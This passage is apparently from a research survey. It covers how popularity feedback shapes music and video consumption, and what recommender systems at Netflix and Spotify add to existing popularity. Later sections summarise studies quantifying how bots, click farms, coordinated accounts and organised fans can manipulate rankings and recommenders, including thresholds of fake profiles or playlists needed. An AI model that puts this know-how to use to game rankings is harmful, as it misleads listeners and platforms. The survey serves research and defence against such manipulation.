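Van de Rijt accepts that influence is real but argues that crowds usually correct their mistakes. He split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half and correlated each half's ranking with the quality ranking, where a correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical. For comparison, he used random samples of downloads from the independent group, in which nobody saw any counts.

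| | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, average of the eight worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 1, no counts shown | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, average of the eight worlds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Experiment 2, no counts shown | 0.83 | 0.75 |

By the later half of experiment 1, people who saw the counts were making almost the same choices as they would have without them. Van de Rijt suggests that the earliest visitors, faced with 48 unknown songs and no guidance, tried a few roughly at random and often missed the best ones, while later visitors could see what others had liked and found good songs faster. In this account, popularity is a useful guide to quality, provided enough people have listened before downloading.

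He considers the correction nearly complete in both experiments, but his figures support this much better for experiment 1. In experiment 2, where the list was sorted by popularity, a clear gap remained, and in one of the eight worlds the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46. In both halves of that world, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere beat the song that came first in the other seven. Salganik and colleagues had found that unpredictability levelled off as visitors arrived, and thought that more visitors would not have changed much. Their measure uses total downloads, which include the early choices and so respond slowly when newer visitors choose differently.

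To see where a longer process would end, van de Rijt ran a new experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. People made seven choices between pairs of things such as wallpapers, song fragments and election candidates. Before choosing, they saw false information that favoured the option fewer people would choose unprompted. The option more people would choose unprompted still ended up ahead in every trial.

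Other experiments have ended with the crowd stuck on the worse option. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, offer a condition that separates the two outcomes. Suppose option A is less appealing than option B. When they are equally popular, the chance that the next person chooses B is higher by d. Some people simply go with whichever option is ahead, however small its lead, so A's chance jumps by an amount M when its share passes 50%. Just past that point, the chance that the next person chooses A is

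0.5 − d/2 + M/2

If M is larger than d, more than half of people choose A, the worse option, once it is barely ahead, so a narrow lead can sustain itself. With d = 0.1 and M = 0.2, 55% choose A at that point. With M = 0.05, only 47.5% do, and A falls back. The researchers reanalysed three experiments, on political preferences, factual questions and matters of taste, each of which gave the same choice to several separate groups. The worse option locked in when M exceeded d and rarely otherwise.

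This is the best recent evidence on the dispute, although it covers choices between two options, not among thousands. A newer study, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), repeated the Music Lab procedure with language models instead of human listeners, so it isn't evidence about human audiences.

On balance, the experiments suggest that quality limits how popular or unpopular a song can become, and that luck affects where it ends up within those limits. A false popularity count alone is very unlikely to turn a song that most people dislike into a lasting hit. But a small lead can decide the order of songs with similar appeal, and a large music catalogue contains a great many of these. Correcting a misleading ranking also depends on a steady supply of new listeners, so a release that gets most of its attention in its first few weeks may be forgotten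 before new listeners can correct its position.

Music Lab also defines "quality" narrowly, as a song's downloads among young, mostly American listeners who saw no download counts and chose which songs to try by their titles and band names. A song loved by a small minority would score badly.

### When a platform also controls exposure

Everyone in Music Lab could reach all 48 songs. Even in the inverted worlds, visitors could scroll to the bottom and find the best song, which is how it recovered. Van de Rijt's argument explicitly covers only settings where nothing restricts access to unpopular options. Recommender systems restrict access all the time. If a system never retrieves a song, hardly any listeners get the chance to correct the mistake.

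The experiments also changed what people believed about popularity, whereas a recommender can change what people hear without showing them how popular it is. Someone listening to autoplay may never see a play count, and so cannot react to it. The tiny effect of signatures on petitions therefore does not set an upper limit on the effect of plays on a streaming service. The large Kickstarter effect cannot be converted into a loop gain either, because it may also include the effect of extra exposure on the site, not just persuasion.

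The difference may not always favour the most popular song. Music Lab showed everyone in a world the same ranking, so it could not direct a song with a small, devoted audience to those listeners in particular, as a personalised system might. To learn which effect is stronger, researchers would have to randomise what the software plays, including by withholding a song from some listeners who would otherwise have heard it.

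## What recommenders add to existing popularity

About 80% of the hours watched on Netflix come from its recommendations, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. That figure overstates what the recommender adds, because some viewers would have searched for the same programme anyway. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated that if Netflix recommended titles at random, the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day would fall by only 16%. Netflix employed nearly all the researchers on both teams.

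To separate taste from the effect of recommendation, Zielnicki and colleagues compared the users to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who get no such recommendation. Let T be the chance that a user in the recommended group watches the title and A the same chance for an average user, with a subscript of 1 if the user sees the recommendation and 0 if not. The gap between the groups, T₁ − A₀, is then the sum of

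selection = T₀ − A₀

exposure = A₁ − A₀

targeting = (T₁ − T₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 average subscribers watches a certain film without a recommendation and 3 in 1,000 watch it with one. Among the subscribers Netflix picks for the film, 16 in 1,000 would watch it without a recommendation and 30 in 1,000 watch it with one. The difference between picked subscribers who get the recommendation and average subscribers who don't is 29 viewers per 1,000. Selection accounts for 15 of them, because the picked subscribers' tastes already made them more likely to watch the film. Exposure accounts for 2, the number that a recommendation adds among average subscribers. Targeting accounts for the other 12, because Netflix picked people who respond unusually well to this recommendation.

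These numbers are invented but close to the real estimates of 51.3% selection, 6.8% exposure and 41.9% targeting. The estimates come from a statistical model of two million users' choices. The model predicted fairly well which titles gained and lost viewers in a randomised experiment that showed some kinds of title more often.

By this estimate, roughly half of a recommended title's advantage comes from taste and half from the recommendation. But the model infers taste from past viewing, which earlier recommendations also influenced. The estimate covers only what one round of recommendations adds, so measuring the effect of many rounds requires other evidence.

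### Simulating the loop

Outsiders can seldom experiment on a platform for long enough to see the feedback loop develop, so many of them simulate it. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from a public dataset of about a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. In each round, they trained a recommender on 80% of the ratings and generated a list of films for every user. The program then chose from each list, favouring films near the top, made up a plausible rating and added it to the user's history. They ran 20 rounds with each of three algorithms:

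- MostPopular recommends the most popular films that a user has not yet seen.
- UserKNN recommends films that people with similar ratings liked.
- BPR learns a list of numbers for each user and film, and uses them to rank films the user might choose above the rest.

The average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds with all three algorithms, and fastest with BPR. Catalogue coverage, the percentage of films that appear in at least one user's list, fell. BPR started with fairly high coverage and lost the most.

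The researchers also explain the rise algebraically. If the data contain D ratings, users add K more from recommendations, and recommended films are more popular than the films in the data by an average of θ, then the average popularity in the data rises by

K × θ / (D + K)

Suppose there are a million ratings, each round adds 10,000 new ones, and the recommended films have on average 100 more ratings each. The average then rises by about one rating per round, and each round starts from a higher average than the last. This derivation assumes that θ is positive in every round, so it shows how popularity bias compounds once it exists, but not that a recommender must have it.

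The loop also changed women's recorded preferences more than men's. Women had given only a quarter of the ratings, and over the rounds their recorded preferences moved towards those of the whole population, which mostly reflected men's ratings. No real person's taste changed, so a recommender trained on such records would serve women less well.

The simulation's main weakness is that its users never find a film on their own. Everything they add to the data comes from a recommendation, which probably exaggerates the feedback loop.

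### Which recommenders concentrate demand

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who can ignore the recommender. It uses Amazon purchases by 1,021 Americans from 2018 to 2020, and plays from 2006 to 2008 by 366 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people listen to. The Last.fm data cover 9,254 artists. The Amazon data cover 1,448 items, which appear to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than individual products.

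After six months of real data for training and testing, the simulation ran for 24 months. At the end of each month, the recommender retrained on the choices made so far. Simulated users made as many choices each day as the real users had. The adoption rate is the probability that a choice comes from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise, the user picked from a pool of 40% generally popular items, 40% items the user had often chosen before and 20% random unfamiliar ones. The researchers tried adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100% with eight recommenders.

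The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, as the Music Lab team did. The table shows the Amazon results and each recommender's accuracy score from a test they ran before the simulation began. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items that users went on to buy are near the top of the list.

| Recommender | Accuracy in the initial test | Share of items recommended in that test | Concentration of purchases as adoption rises |
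|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 0.20 | 2% | Rises sharply |
| DCN-V2 | 0.17 | 4% | Rises sharply |
| BPR | 0.25 | 7% | Rises sharply |
| NGCF | 0.23 | 39% | Mostly levels off |
| NeuMF | 0.30 | 41% | Mostly levels off |
| DeepFM | 0.11 | 56% | Mostly levels off |
| ItemKNN | 0.12 | 61% | Changes least |
| SGL | 0.36 | 71% | Mostly levels off |

The three recommenders that concentrated purchases most were the ones that recommended under a tenth of the items at the start. SGL was the most accurate and also recommended the most items, so accuracy did not require such a narrow selection. This suggests that low coverage is a simple warning sign, since a platform can measure it before the feedback loop starts.

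SpectralCF had the strongest effect, raising the final Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one example, increasing adoption from 20% to 80% raised coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of every other item shown, by up to 86%. ItemKNN, which recommends items that the same people tend to buy, also helped the bestsellers but moved some purchases to mid-ranked and niche items.

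The effects were much weaker for music. Concentration changed little with adoption and was often highest at intermediate rates. The top artists got more plays from their existing listeners but gained almost no new ones. SpectralCF, which recommended only a narrow range of items on Amazon, had recommended 57% of the artists in the Last.fm test, and it left the number of listeners per artist almost unchanged. ItemKNN brought new listeners to niche artists.

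In this case, a service that counts only plays would see the top artists pull ahead and might wrongly conclude that their audience was growing. However, the sample contains only 366 listeners, from before the streaming era, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a modern service.

### Individual and collective diversity

Individual diversity is the variety in what one person consumes, and collective diversity is the variety across everyone. One can rise while the other falls. If four listeners each play a different song, and a recommender then leads them all to play the same two of those songs, each listener hears twice as many songs, but the group hears only two instead of four. Some researchers call this the diversity paradox.

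In a simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, users with higher adoption rates generally ended up spreading their choices more evenly, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, purchases as a whole became more concentrated. But at every fixed adoption rate, individual choices became less even over the months.

Both findings can be true at once. The invented Gini coefficients below, where higher means less even, show the pattern.

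| Adoption rate | After 1 month | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

At either date, the users who follow more recommendations have more even listening. Over time, everyone's listening becomes less even.

Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory and attribute the decline to the feedback loop, but their evidence for that cause is weak. The decline was similar whatever the adoption rate, so something other than recommendations may cause it, such as the simulated users' tendency to return to old favourites even when they choose for themselves. The measure may also contribute, because it covers only items that a user has already chosen. Someone who has played three artists once each has a Gini coefficient of zero. After a year of listening, they will have played some artists far more than others, and the coefficient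 will have risen even if their taste is as broad as ever.

The simulated runs differ only in adoption, so comparing them at the same date isolates what the recommender adds better than measuring change over time does. Change over time is still useful to measure because a platform that checks its users only once could miss a steady decline.

### What a Spotify playlist adds

The most popular playlists tend to contain songs that would have done well anyway. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, used Spotify data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate how many streams the playlists themselves caused, with different methods for different kinds of playlist.

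Editors choose the songs for Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers at the time. Aguiar and Waldfogel assumed that a song's own popularity changes gradually, so they attributed a sudden jump on the day it joined the playlist to the playlist itself. When Kane Brown's "What Ifs" joined in October 2017, its daily US streams rose by roughly 100,000, and when it left four weeks later they fell by about as much. Across many songs, a place on the list added an average of 19.4 million streams over a typical stay of 74 days. That is almost a quarter of the average total for songs on the playlist, so about three-quarters of their streams would probably have come without it.

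This estimate has some weaknesses. Streams were often already rising when editors added a song, and other playlists sometimes added it at about the same time. The daily data also cover only songs in a country's top 200, so they cannot show how the same placement would affect an unknown song.

Software fills the Global Top 50 with the most-streamed songs of the previous day or two, so a place on the list depends almost entirely on popularity. The songs ranked 50th and 51st are nearly equally popular, but only the first is on the list. Streams normally fell by about 2% from one rank to the next, but by 6% between these two. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate the list's effect at just under 5% of a song's daily streams, or about 3 million streams over a typical stay. A cut-off on a real chart can therefore give a song an advantage, but the advantage here was far smaller than the threefold jump in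 the earlier invented top-ten example.

New Music Friday is an editorial playlist with a separate version for each country. Its songs are brand new, so they have no earlier streams for comparison. Aguiar and Waldfogel instead looked at songs that editors ranked differently in different countries. In a simple comparison, songs in first place were over 80 percentage points more likely to reach a country's top 200 than songs in 50th place. When they compared each song only with itself in other countries, the gap shrank to just under 50 points. The difference of more than 30 points reflects the editors' skill at putting promising songs first.

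Editors might still rank songs differently between countries because tastes differ, but the results changed little when the researchers compared only countries with a common language or left out domestic music. Lists in countries with large music markets also include more domestic songs, which pushes foreign songs down for reasons unrelated to their appeal. When the researchers used this variation in rank, they got a similar but less precise estimate.

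First place on the US New Music Friday list added about 14 million streams, and fifth place about 2 million. Songs leave the list after a week, but the effect was still visible 100 days later. This could be a feedback loop, in which the plays from that week led the recommender to play the song elsewhere, or it could be the result of listeners saving a song they liked. The public data are not enough to distinguish the two.

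Editors can also use this influence to work against existing popularity. *Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen) reports that independent labels' share of Spotify's new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Spotify's playlists promoted new independent songs more than the songs' later success justified, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels.

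### Recommendation and variety on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that Spotify ran in spring 2019 on 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts to try. The control group got the podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country, while the other group got personal recommendations based on their music listening.

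Personal recommendations led to 29% more podcast plays. Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories each person heard was 11.5% lower, but the differences between people's mixes of categories were 6% greater. This is the opposite of the diversity paradox, in which each person's choices become more varied while the group's become less varied.

All control users with the same demographic profile saw the same ten podcasts, so the comparison was already likely to show greater collective diversity. The experiment also left out the feedback loop, because Spotify did not update the recommendations during the two weeks and the row disappeared once a user had played or followed a podcast.

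The evidence on music from the same period is observational. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) examined about 70 billion plays by over 100 million users in July 2019. They placed every song in a mathematical space where songs that often share playlists are close together, and measured how tightly each user's songs clustered. By this measure, two Beatles songs are less varied than a funk song and a Gregorian chant, a difference the Gini coefficient cannot capture.

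Anderson and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of users, the songs they chose themselves were more varied than those from radio, algorithmic and editorial playlists. Users whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to shift towards choosing for themselves. But Anderson and colleagues say that their data do not show cause, and people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same.

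*Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, sorted users into four types and found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push listening diversity in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. French radio stations repeated songs more than these users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

The Spotify studies describe recommenders that are now six or more years old. The best recent platform experiment is on video.

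### Newer recommenders at Netflix

From February to April 2025, Netflix kept some users on an old version of its recommender while the others received every improvement as it came out. Aridor and colleagues compared the two groups, about 8.6 million subscribers in all, over 60 days. They divided titles by number of plays into "superstars" (the top 5%), the "long tail" (the bottom half) and the "middle tail" (everything between).

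The newer versions recommended fewer superstars and more middle-tail titles, and plays shifted in the same direction. To measure concentration, the researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

HHI = Σᵢ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is title i's share of the total. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Users also watched 0.4% more hours and 1.2% more distinct titles, so the shift away from hits did not put them off.

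Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender falls back on a popular title when it cannot predict what a user would like best. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) describes the same tendency when a personalised system has too little data about a user. A better algorithm learns more from the same data, so it falls back on popular titles less often. Middle-tail titles benefit most, because enough people have watched them for the algorithm to predict who else would. Long-tail titles have too little data, and their share barely changed.

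This is strong evidence that a better recommender can reduce popularity bias, and none of the changes was designed to promote less popular titles. But the experiment compares a newer recommender with an older one that was already very good, so it does not show whether either concentrates viewing more than no recommender would. Netflix runs such tests on a small fraction of its members, so everyone else largely determined how popular each title was overall, and the experiment could not show what feedback loop the old version would have created by itself.

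### Why the findings disagree

The disagreement comes partly from comparing recommenders with different alternatives. A personalised recommender spreads demand more widely than a chart of the most popular items does, but it may still concentrate demand more than if people chose for themselves.

| Study | Comparison | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansoury and colleagues | Later rounds with earlier ones | Not measured directly | Lower |
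| Barlacchi and colleagues, Amazon | High adoption with none | Slightly higher for most recommenders | Lower |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, Last.fm | High adoption with none | Higher | Little change |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personal recommendations with popular ones | Lower | Higher |
| Aridor and colleagues | Newer recommender with older one | More distinct titles | Higher |

Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or higher but reduced collective diversity. They attribute the difference to the two studies' different algorithms, settings and measures. Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were spread across products, while Holtz and colleagues looked at podcast categories. Listeners can spread out across categories even while the biggest show in each category grows.

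Different measures can give different answers from the same data. Zielnicki and colleagues used their model to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender.

| Replacement | Chance of watching anything | Gini coefficient | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method in 2015 | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

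A switch to popular titles barely changes the Gini coefficient for viewing but raises the HHI sharply. For example, suppose that in a catalogue of 100 songs, ten have 10% of the plays each and the other 90 have none. If one of the ten grows to 55% and the other nine shrink to 5% each, the HHI rises from 0.10 to about 0.33, but the Gini coefficient rises only from 0.90 to about 0.95, because the 90 songs without plays had already brought it close to its maximum. In large catalogues, where most items have very small audiences, the Gini coefficient can change little even when plays shift substantially among the hits. The HHI, however, would barely change if thousands of obscure songs lost all their listeners.

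The table also suggests that Netflix's current recommender makes viewing only slightly more concentrated than random recommendations would, while simpler methods make it much more concentrated. The researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which probably makes the current system look better by comparison. Their model also replaces the recommendations without simulating the effect on later rounds of training.

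Popularity bias therefore varies between recommenders, depending on how much of the catalogue the algorithm covers and how much it can learn from few plays. But even at Netflix, the least-watched half of the catalogue gained almost nothing from better algorithms. A new song on a music service likewise gains almost nothing from a better algorithm until enough people have played it, so its backers have a reason to supply those first plays themselves.

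## How automated and coordinated traffic is amplified

A new song's first plays can come from a script or from people paid to play it, as well as from ordinary listeners. The simplest ranker sorts songs by total plays, so a song with 1,000 plays gets the same place whether all of them came from listeners or 100 came from a script.

Personalised recommenders also take account of who played a song, so scripted plays mainly affect listeners whose histories resemble those of the scripted accounts.

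Services usually hold more data than a play count. For *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), researchers recorded 12 people, some conventional bots and some AI agents browsing the web, and trained four models to use the session data to tell them apart. All four models identified all 24 human visits in the test, and their only mistakes were confusing bots and agents with each other. This was a small laboratory test on web pages, and fraudsters on a real service have more reason to imitate people, but it suggests that a service's records may contain evidence of automated traffic that a ranker based on counts doesn't use.

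### Bots, click farms, fans and AI agents

A bot here is a program that operates an account and plays songs with nobody listening. One operator can run a great many bots. A click farm sells similar results but employs people to play, like or follow whatever the customer wants to promote.

Organised fans are real listeners who agree to play a song or add it to their playlists, usually to help the artist do well. They like the music, but their play counts also reflect the campaign. Someone who would normally hear a new single five times in a week may leave it on repeat overnight.

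A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a particular user and decides some of the steps itself. If the user wants music for a dinner party, the agent might sample thirty songs and keep eight. The streaming service logs thirty plays, most of them for songs that no person heard, even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

| Source of the plays | Automated? | Coordinated? | Does anyone behind the plays like the song? |
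|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | Yes | Usually | Probably not |
| Click farm | Partly or not at all | Yes | Only by chance |
| Organised fans | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Personal AI agent | Yes | Not by arrangement | Possibly its user |

Streaming services call a play an artificial stream if they judge that it does not reflect genuine listening. A bot's play clearly qualifies, but a fan's fortieth play of the night with the sound off is harder to classify. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) warn in *CoSimRec*, a simulation study of coordinated accounts, that real coordinated accounts need not be automated or deceptive. People also act together when they join a civic campaign or respond to an emergency.

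Plays from bots and fans add about equally to a song's play count, but their source can affect who is recommended the song next. Fans have listened to a lot of similar music, so a personalised recommender is likely to recommend their song to people who will enjoy it. If the plays come from bots with random histories, the recommender may choose people who skip the song. A planted play can therefore lead to as many further exposures as a fan's play, but its loop gain may be lower because fewer of those exposures turn into plays.

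### Ten extra plays, early and late

In Pólya's urn, the effect of extra plays depends on when they arrive, because a song's expected long-run share equals its current share of the plays. If two songs have n plays each and someone adds m plays to one of them, its expected share becomes

(n + m) / (2n + m)

If two songs have 10 plays each, adding 10 plays to one raises its share of their combined plays from 50% to 67% (20 out of 30). If they have 1,000 plays each, adding 10 raises the share only to 50.25% (1,010 out of 2,010), and reaching 67% would take 1,000 added plays.

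The table also shows how likely the promoted song is to end up ahead. The last column uses the earlier power rule with g = 2, where feedback is stronger and one song eventually gets every new play.

| Plays each song has before ten are added to one | Expected share of promoted song | Chance that it finishes ahead | Chance that it takes over if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% | 97% | Over 99% |
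| 100 | 52.4% | 76% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 50.25% | 59% | 65% |

When each song already has 1,000 plays, the ten additions hardly change the expected share, but they still raise the chance of finishing ahead from 50% to 59%. Most of those wins are narrow in Pólya's urn, but there are no narrow wins at g = 2, so even late additions help a song in a close race.

Over the next 10,000 plays, the early push brings the song about 1,667 more plays than expected without it, or 167 for each play added. The late push brings 25 more, or 2.5 for each play added. The total number of plays in the urn model is fixed, so the other song loses as many plays as this one gains.

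Deleting the false plays helps only if the service does it quickly. Suppose two songs each had 10 plays, one then got 10 false plays, and the service deleted them after listeners had added some plays of their own.

| Listeners' plays before the deletion | Expected share of promoted song after the deletion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 55.6% |
| 100 | 63.9% |
| 1,000 | 66.3% |

After listeners have made 100 plays, an average of about 67 have gone to the promoted song. These plays are genuine, so the service has no reason to delete them. Deleting the ten false plays at that point removes less than a fifth of the advantage they created.

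A few honest reviews can be enough to protect an item's average rating from false ones. In Fujisaki and Yang's rating simulation, a malicious reviewer who posted only two false ratings barely reduced the accuracy of the displayed averages when each item already had five to ten honest reviews.

Even an established song can be manipulated, because many charts count only recent plays. If a ranker uses the past week's plays, a song with a million plays in total may have only ten that count, and ten fake plays would double its score. A song is easier to manipulate when the ranker is using little honest data about it, whether the song is old or new.

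### Coordinated accounts in a simulated loop

In the urn model, plays lead to exposure at a fixed rate. CoSimRec, a simulation by Li, Shao and Lyu, measures how much exposure coordinated accounts gain under different recommenders. It uses public data on news reading (MIND), film ratings (MovieLens) and music listening (Last.fm). The main experiment had 200 simulated accounts and 1,000 items, including 40 targets that the coordinated accounts tried to promote. In each of 30 steps, the coordinated accounts engaged with the targets, the recommender gave every ordinary user a list of ten items, and those users' simulated responses went back into the data.

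For every run with a campaign, the researchers made a matching run without one. It had the same users, the same items, the same recommender and the same random seed, and the targets were still in the catalogue. Their main measure is the share of ordinary users' recommendation slots that the targets fill:

lift = share of slots with the campaign − share of slots without it

The measure excludes the coordinated accounts' own lists. A target that would have appeared anyway adds nothing to the lift, because it also appears in the matching run. The measure doesn't depend on whether users click, although their clicks can affect later lists.

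The study tested three simple rankers. One picked items at random, and another ranked them by accumulated engagement. The third, called the feedback ranker, combined accumulated engagement with each user's interests, the behaviour of similar users, freshness and quality. The table shows the lift from the larger of two campaigns (1,120 planted interactions), averaged over ten runs.

| Data | Random | Popularity | Feedback |
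|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
| Music (Last.fm) | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.394 |

A lift of 0.470 means that the targets took almost five more places in every list of ten. At 0.026, they took one more place in about every four lists. The lift was zero under random ranking, which shows that the recommender had to respond to engagement to produce a lift, and that putting the targets in the catalogue was not enough.

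Users received at most 60,000 recommendations in a run, so each planted interaction led to at most about 25 extra exposures in the music simulation with popularity ranking, and to fewer than two in the news simulation. These figures cover all 30 steps and include exposures that followed from ordinary users' own responses. They are not estimates of loop gain, because they count exposures rather than plays.

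Li, Shao and Lyu suggest that music may be more vulnerable than news because people return to the same artists, which lets popularity build up, while news goes out of date, but they did not test this explanation. The music figure is unusually high partly because the simulation was small. When they kept the campaign the same size and raised the number of users from 200 to 1,000, the lift on Last.fm fell, as expected from the urn model.

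The simulated users are the weakest part of the study. They respond according to a formula that the researchers chose and applied to all three datasets. For the news data, the researchers also tried replacing the formula with a model fitted to real clicks, and the lift under the feedback ranker rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.102. The fitted model predicted clicks only moderately well, but the lift evidently did not depend on one particular formula.

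### Recommenders that resisted

Several learned models were much harder to influence. Matrix factorisation had low lifts on the news and film data, both in its plain form and when trained with BPR, the ranking method from the film simulation by Mansoury and colleagues. But on the music data, the same campaign gave the plain version a lift of 0.259 and the BPR version only 0.015. A platform therefore can't assume that a learned model is safe, even if it was hard to manipulate in another catalogue.

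The researchers ran a separate test on LightGCN, a model that learns from the network of links between users and items. They tried to promote nine films, one at a time: three obscure, three moderately popular and three very popular. The table shows the average lift for different proportions of fake profiles.

| Fake profiles | Obscure films | Moderately popular films | Very popular films |
|---|---|---|---|
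| Up to 15% | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 25% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| 30% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

At 25%, fake profiles number one for every three or four real ones, which would be an enormous operation on a large service. Another kind of fake profile had almost no effect at any proportion. The researchers used only five random seeds per film and one training schedule, and they say 25% is not a general threshold.

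A smaller test of LightGCN suggests why a campaign can seem to have no effect for so long. With 5% fake profiles, an obscure film rose by more than 1,250 places in the model's ranking but never reached a top-20 list. The success rate for reaching the top 20 was about 5% with 10% fake profiles and 97% with 20%. A campaign can therefore move an item a long way without ordinary users seeing it, and a modest increase in effort can then put it in front of nearly everyone. The model's accuracy on other films barely changed, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the manipulation.

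### What a few hundred playlists can do

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, found that much smaller groups could influence a music recommender. They studied organised fans who each add one new song to a playlist of their own. The researchers trained a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer had used for playlist continuation, using playlists from a set of one million that US Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. They then gave the model the opening songs of 10,000 other playlists and checked how often it recommended the new song.

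Even without a campaign, the model favoured popular songs, recommending those common in the training playlists about 1.8 times as often as their frequency in training would suggest. For example, it would recommend a song found in 2% of the training playlists for 3.6% of the test playlists. Many rare songs got no recommendations. This popularity bias appeared in a single round, before anyone had listened to the recommendations and added to the data.

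To measure what the fans achieved, the researchers divided the song's success by the size of the group:

amplification = share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song / share of training playlists that the fans changed

The song was new, so it would not have been recommended without the campaign. An amplification of 1 means the song is as common in the recommendations as in the training data. The highest amplification was about 25, and in that case the song got about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data.

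According to the paper's introduction, groups with as few as 60 playlists can achieve an amplification of up to 25. The detailed results give that figure for 0.025% of the playlists, which is about 250. Either group is tiny compared with the full million playlists, but the effect is also small in absolute terms. Twenty-five times 0.025% is about 0.6%, so the model recommended the song for roughly 60 of the 10,000 test playlists.

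The table compares fans who coordinated their additions with fans who added the song at random points in their playlists. The shares in the last two columns follow from the reported amplification.

| Playlists changed | Amplification, coordinated | Amplification, random | Test playlists reached, coordinated | Test playlists reached, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 22.8 | 0 | 0.5% | 0% |
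| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Coordination made the greatest difference to the smallest groups. As groups grew, each playlist had less effect, but the song still reached more people. Results varied a lot between training runs. With 1,000 playlists and random placement, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so the same effort could easily produce nothing.

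Baumann and Mendler-Dünner present this as a way for fans to help overlooked artists. The new song took recommendations from songs of all levels of popularity, and the quality of the model's other recommendations hardly changed. However, the model cannot distinguish a fan club from one person who controls 250 accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person with many playlists could use the method for private gain, and that famous artists could use it to widen their lead.

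In the paper's example, a song that earns $40 from 10,000 streams would earn $1,000 with an amplification of 25. This assumes that streams rise in proportion to recommendations, which the paper does not test. It also does not retrain the model on what listeners did next. The experiment shows that a small group can get a song into other people's recommendations, but not whether the song would then keep spreading.

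### Why the thresholds differ

Influencing LightGCN took about 25% fake profiles, while influencing the Deezer model took 0.025% of playlists, a thousandth of that. Part of the gap arises because the two studies measure success differently. If the LightGCN lists had ten places, as in the main CoSimRec experiment, a single film could fill at most a tenth of the slots, and a lift of 0.035 would mean the film appeared in about 35% of lists. On that assumption, both results can go in the same table.

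| | Share of training data involved | Lists that include the target | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer model, about 250 playlists | 0.025% | 0.6% | 25 |
| LightGCN, first clear effect | 25% | About 35% | About 1.4 |

The fans' success would barely show up in CoSimRec's results, because CoSimRec measures whether a campaign reaches the audience at large. A song in 0.6% of ten-item lists takes up 0.06% of the slots, a lift of 0.0006. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner instead measure whether a campaign gets more than its share.

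This doesn't explain the whole gap. With 2% of the playlists, fans achieved an amplification of about 10, meaning the model recommended the song for roughly a fifth of the test playlists. LightGCN showed no effect even at 15%. The recommendation lists may have differed in length, and a longer list is easier to get into. The Deezer model also uses the order of songs within a playlist, while LightGCN uses only links between users and items. The fans' plan suited the Deezer model, whereas Li, Shao and Lyu tried only two kinds of fake profile.

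The amount of existing data probably matters most. The film dataset has about 270 ratings per film. In the playlist dataset, nearly half of the songs appear only once, so a few hundred additions can outweigh the rest of the model's data on a small part of the catalogue. Many songs are like the nearly empty urns in the timing example, while most films are like the full ones.

Together, these results suggest that a small group needs few resources to get a song its first recommendations, but would need many to reach a mass audience by manipulating a learned model directly. The first recommendations help most when listeners like the song, because their plays can then lead the system to recommend it to more people.

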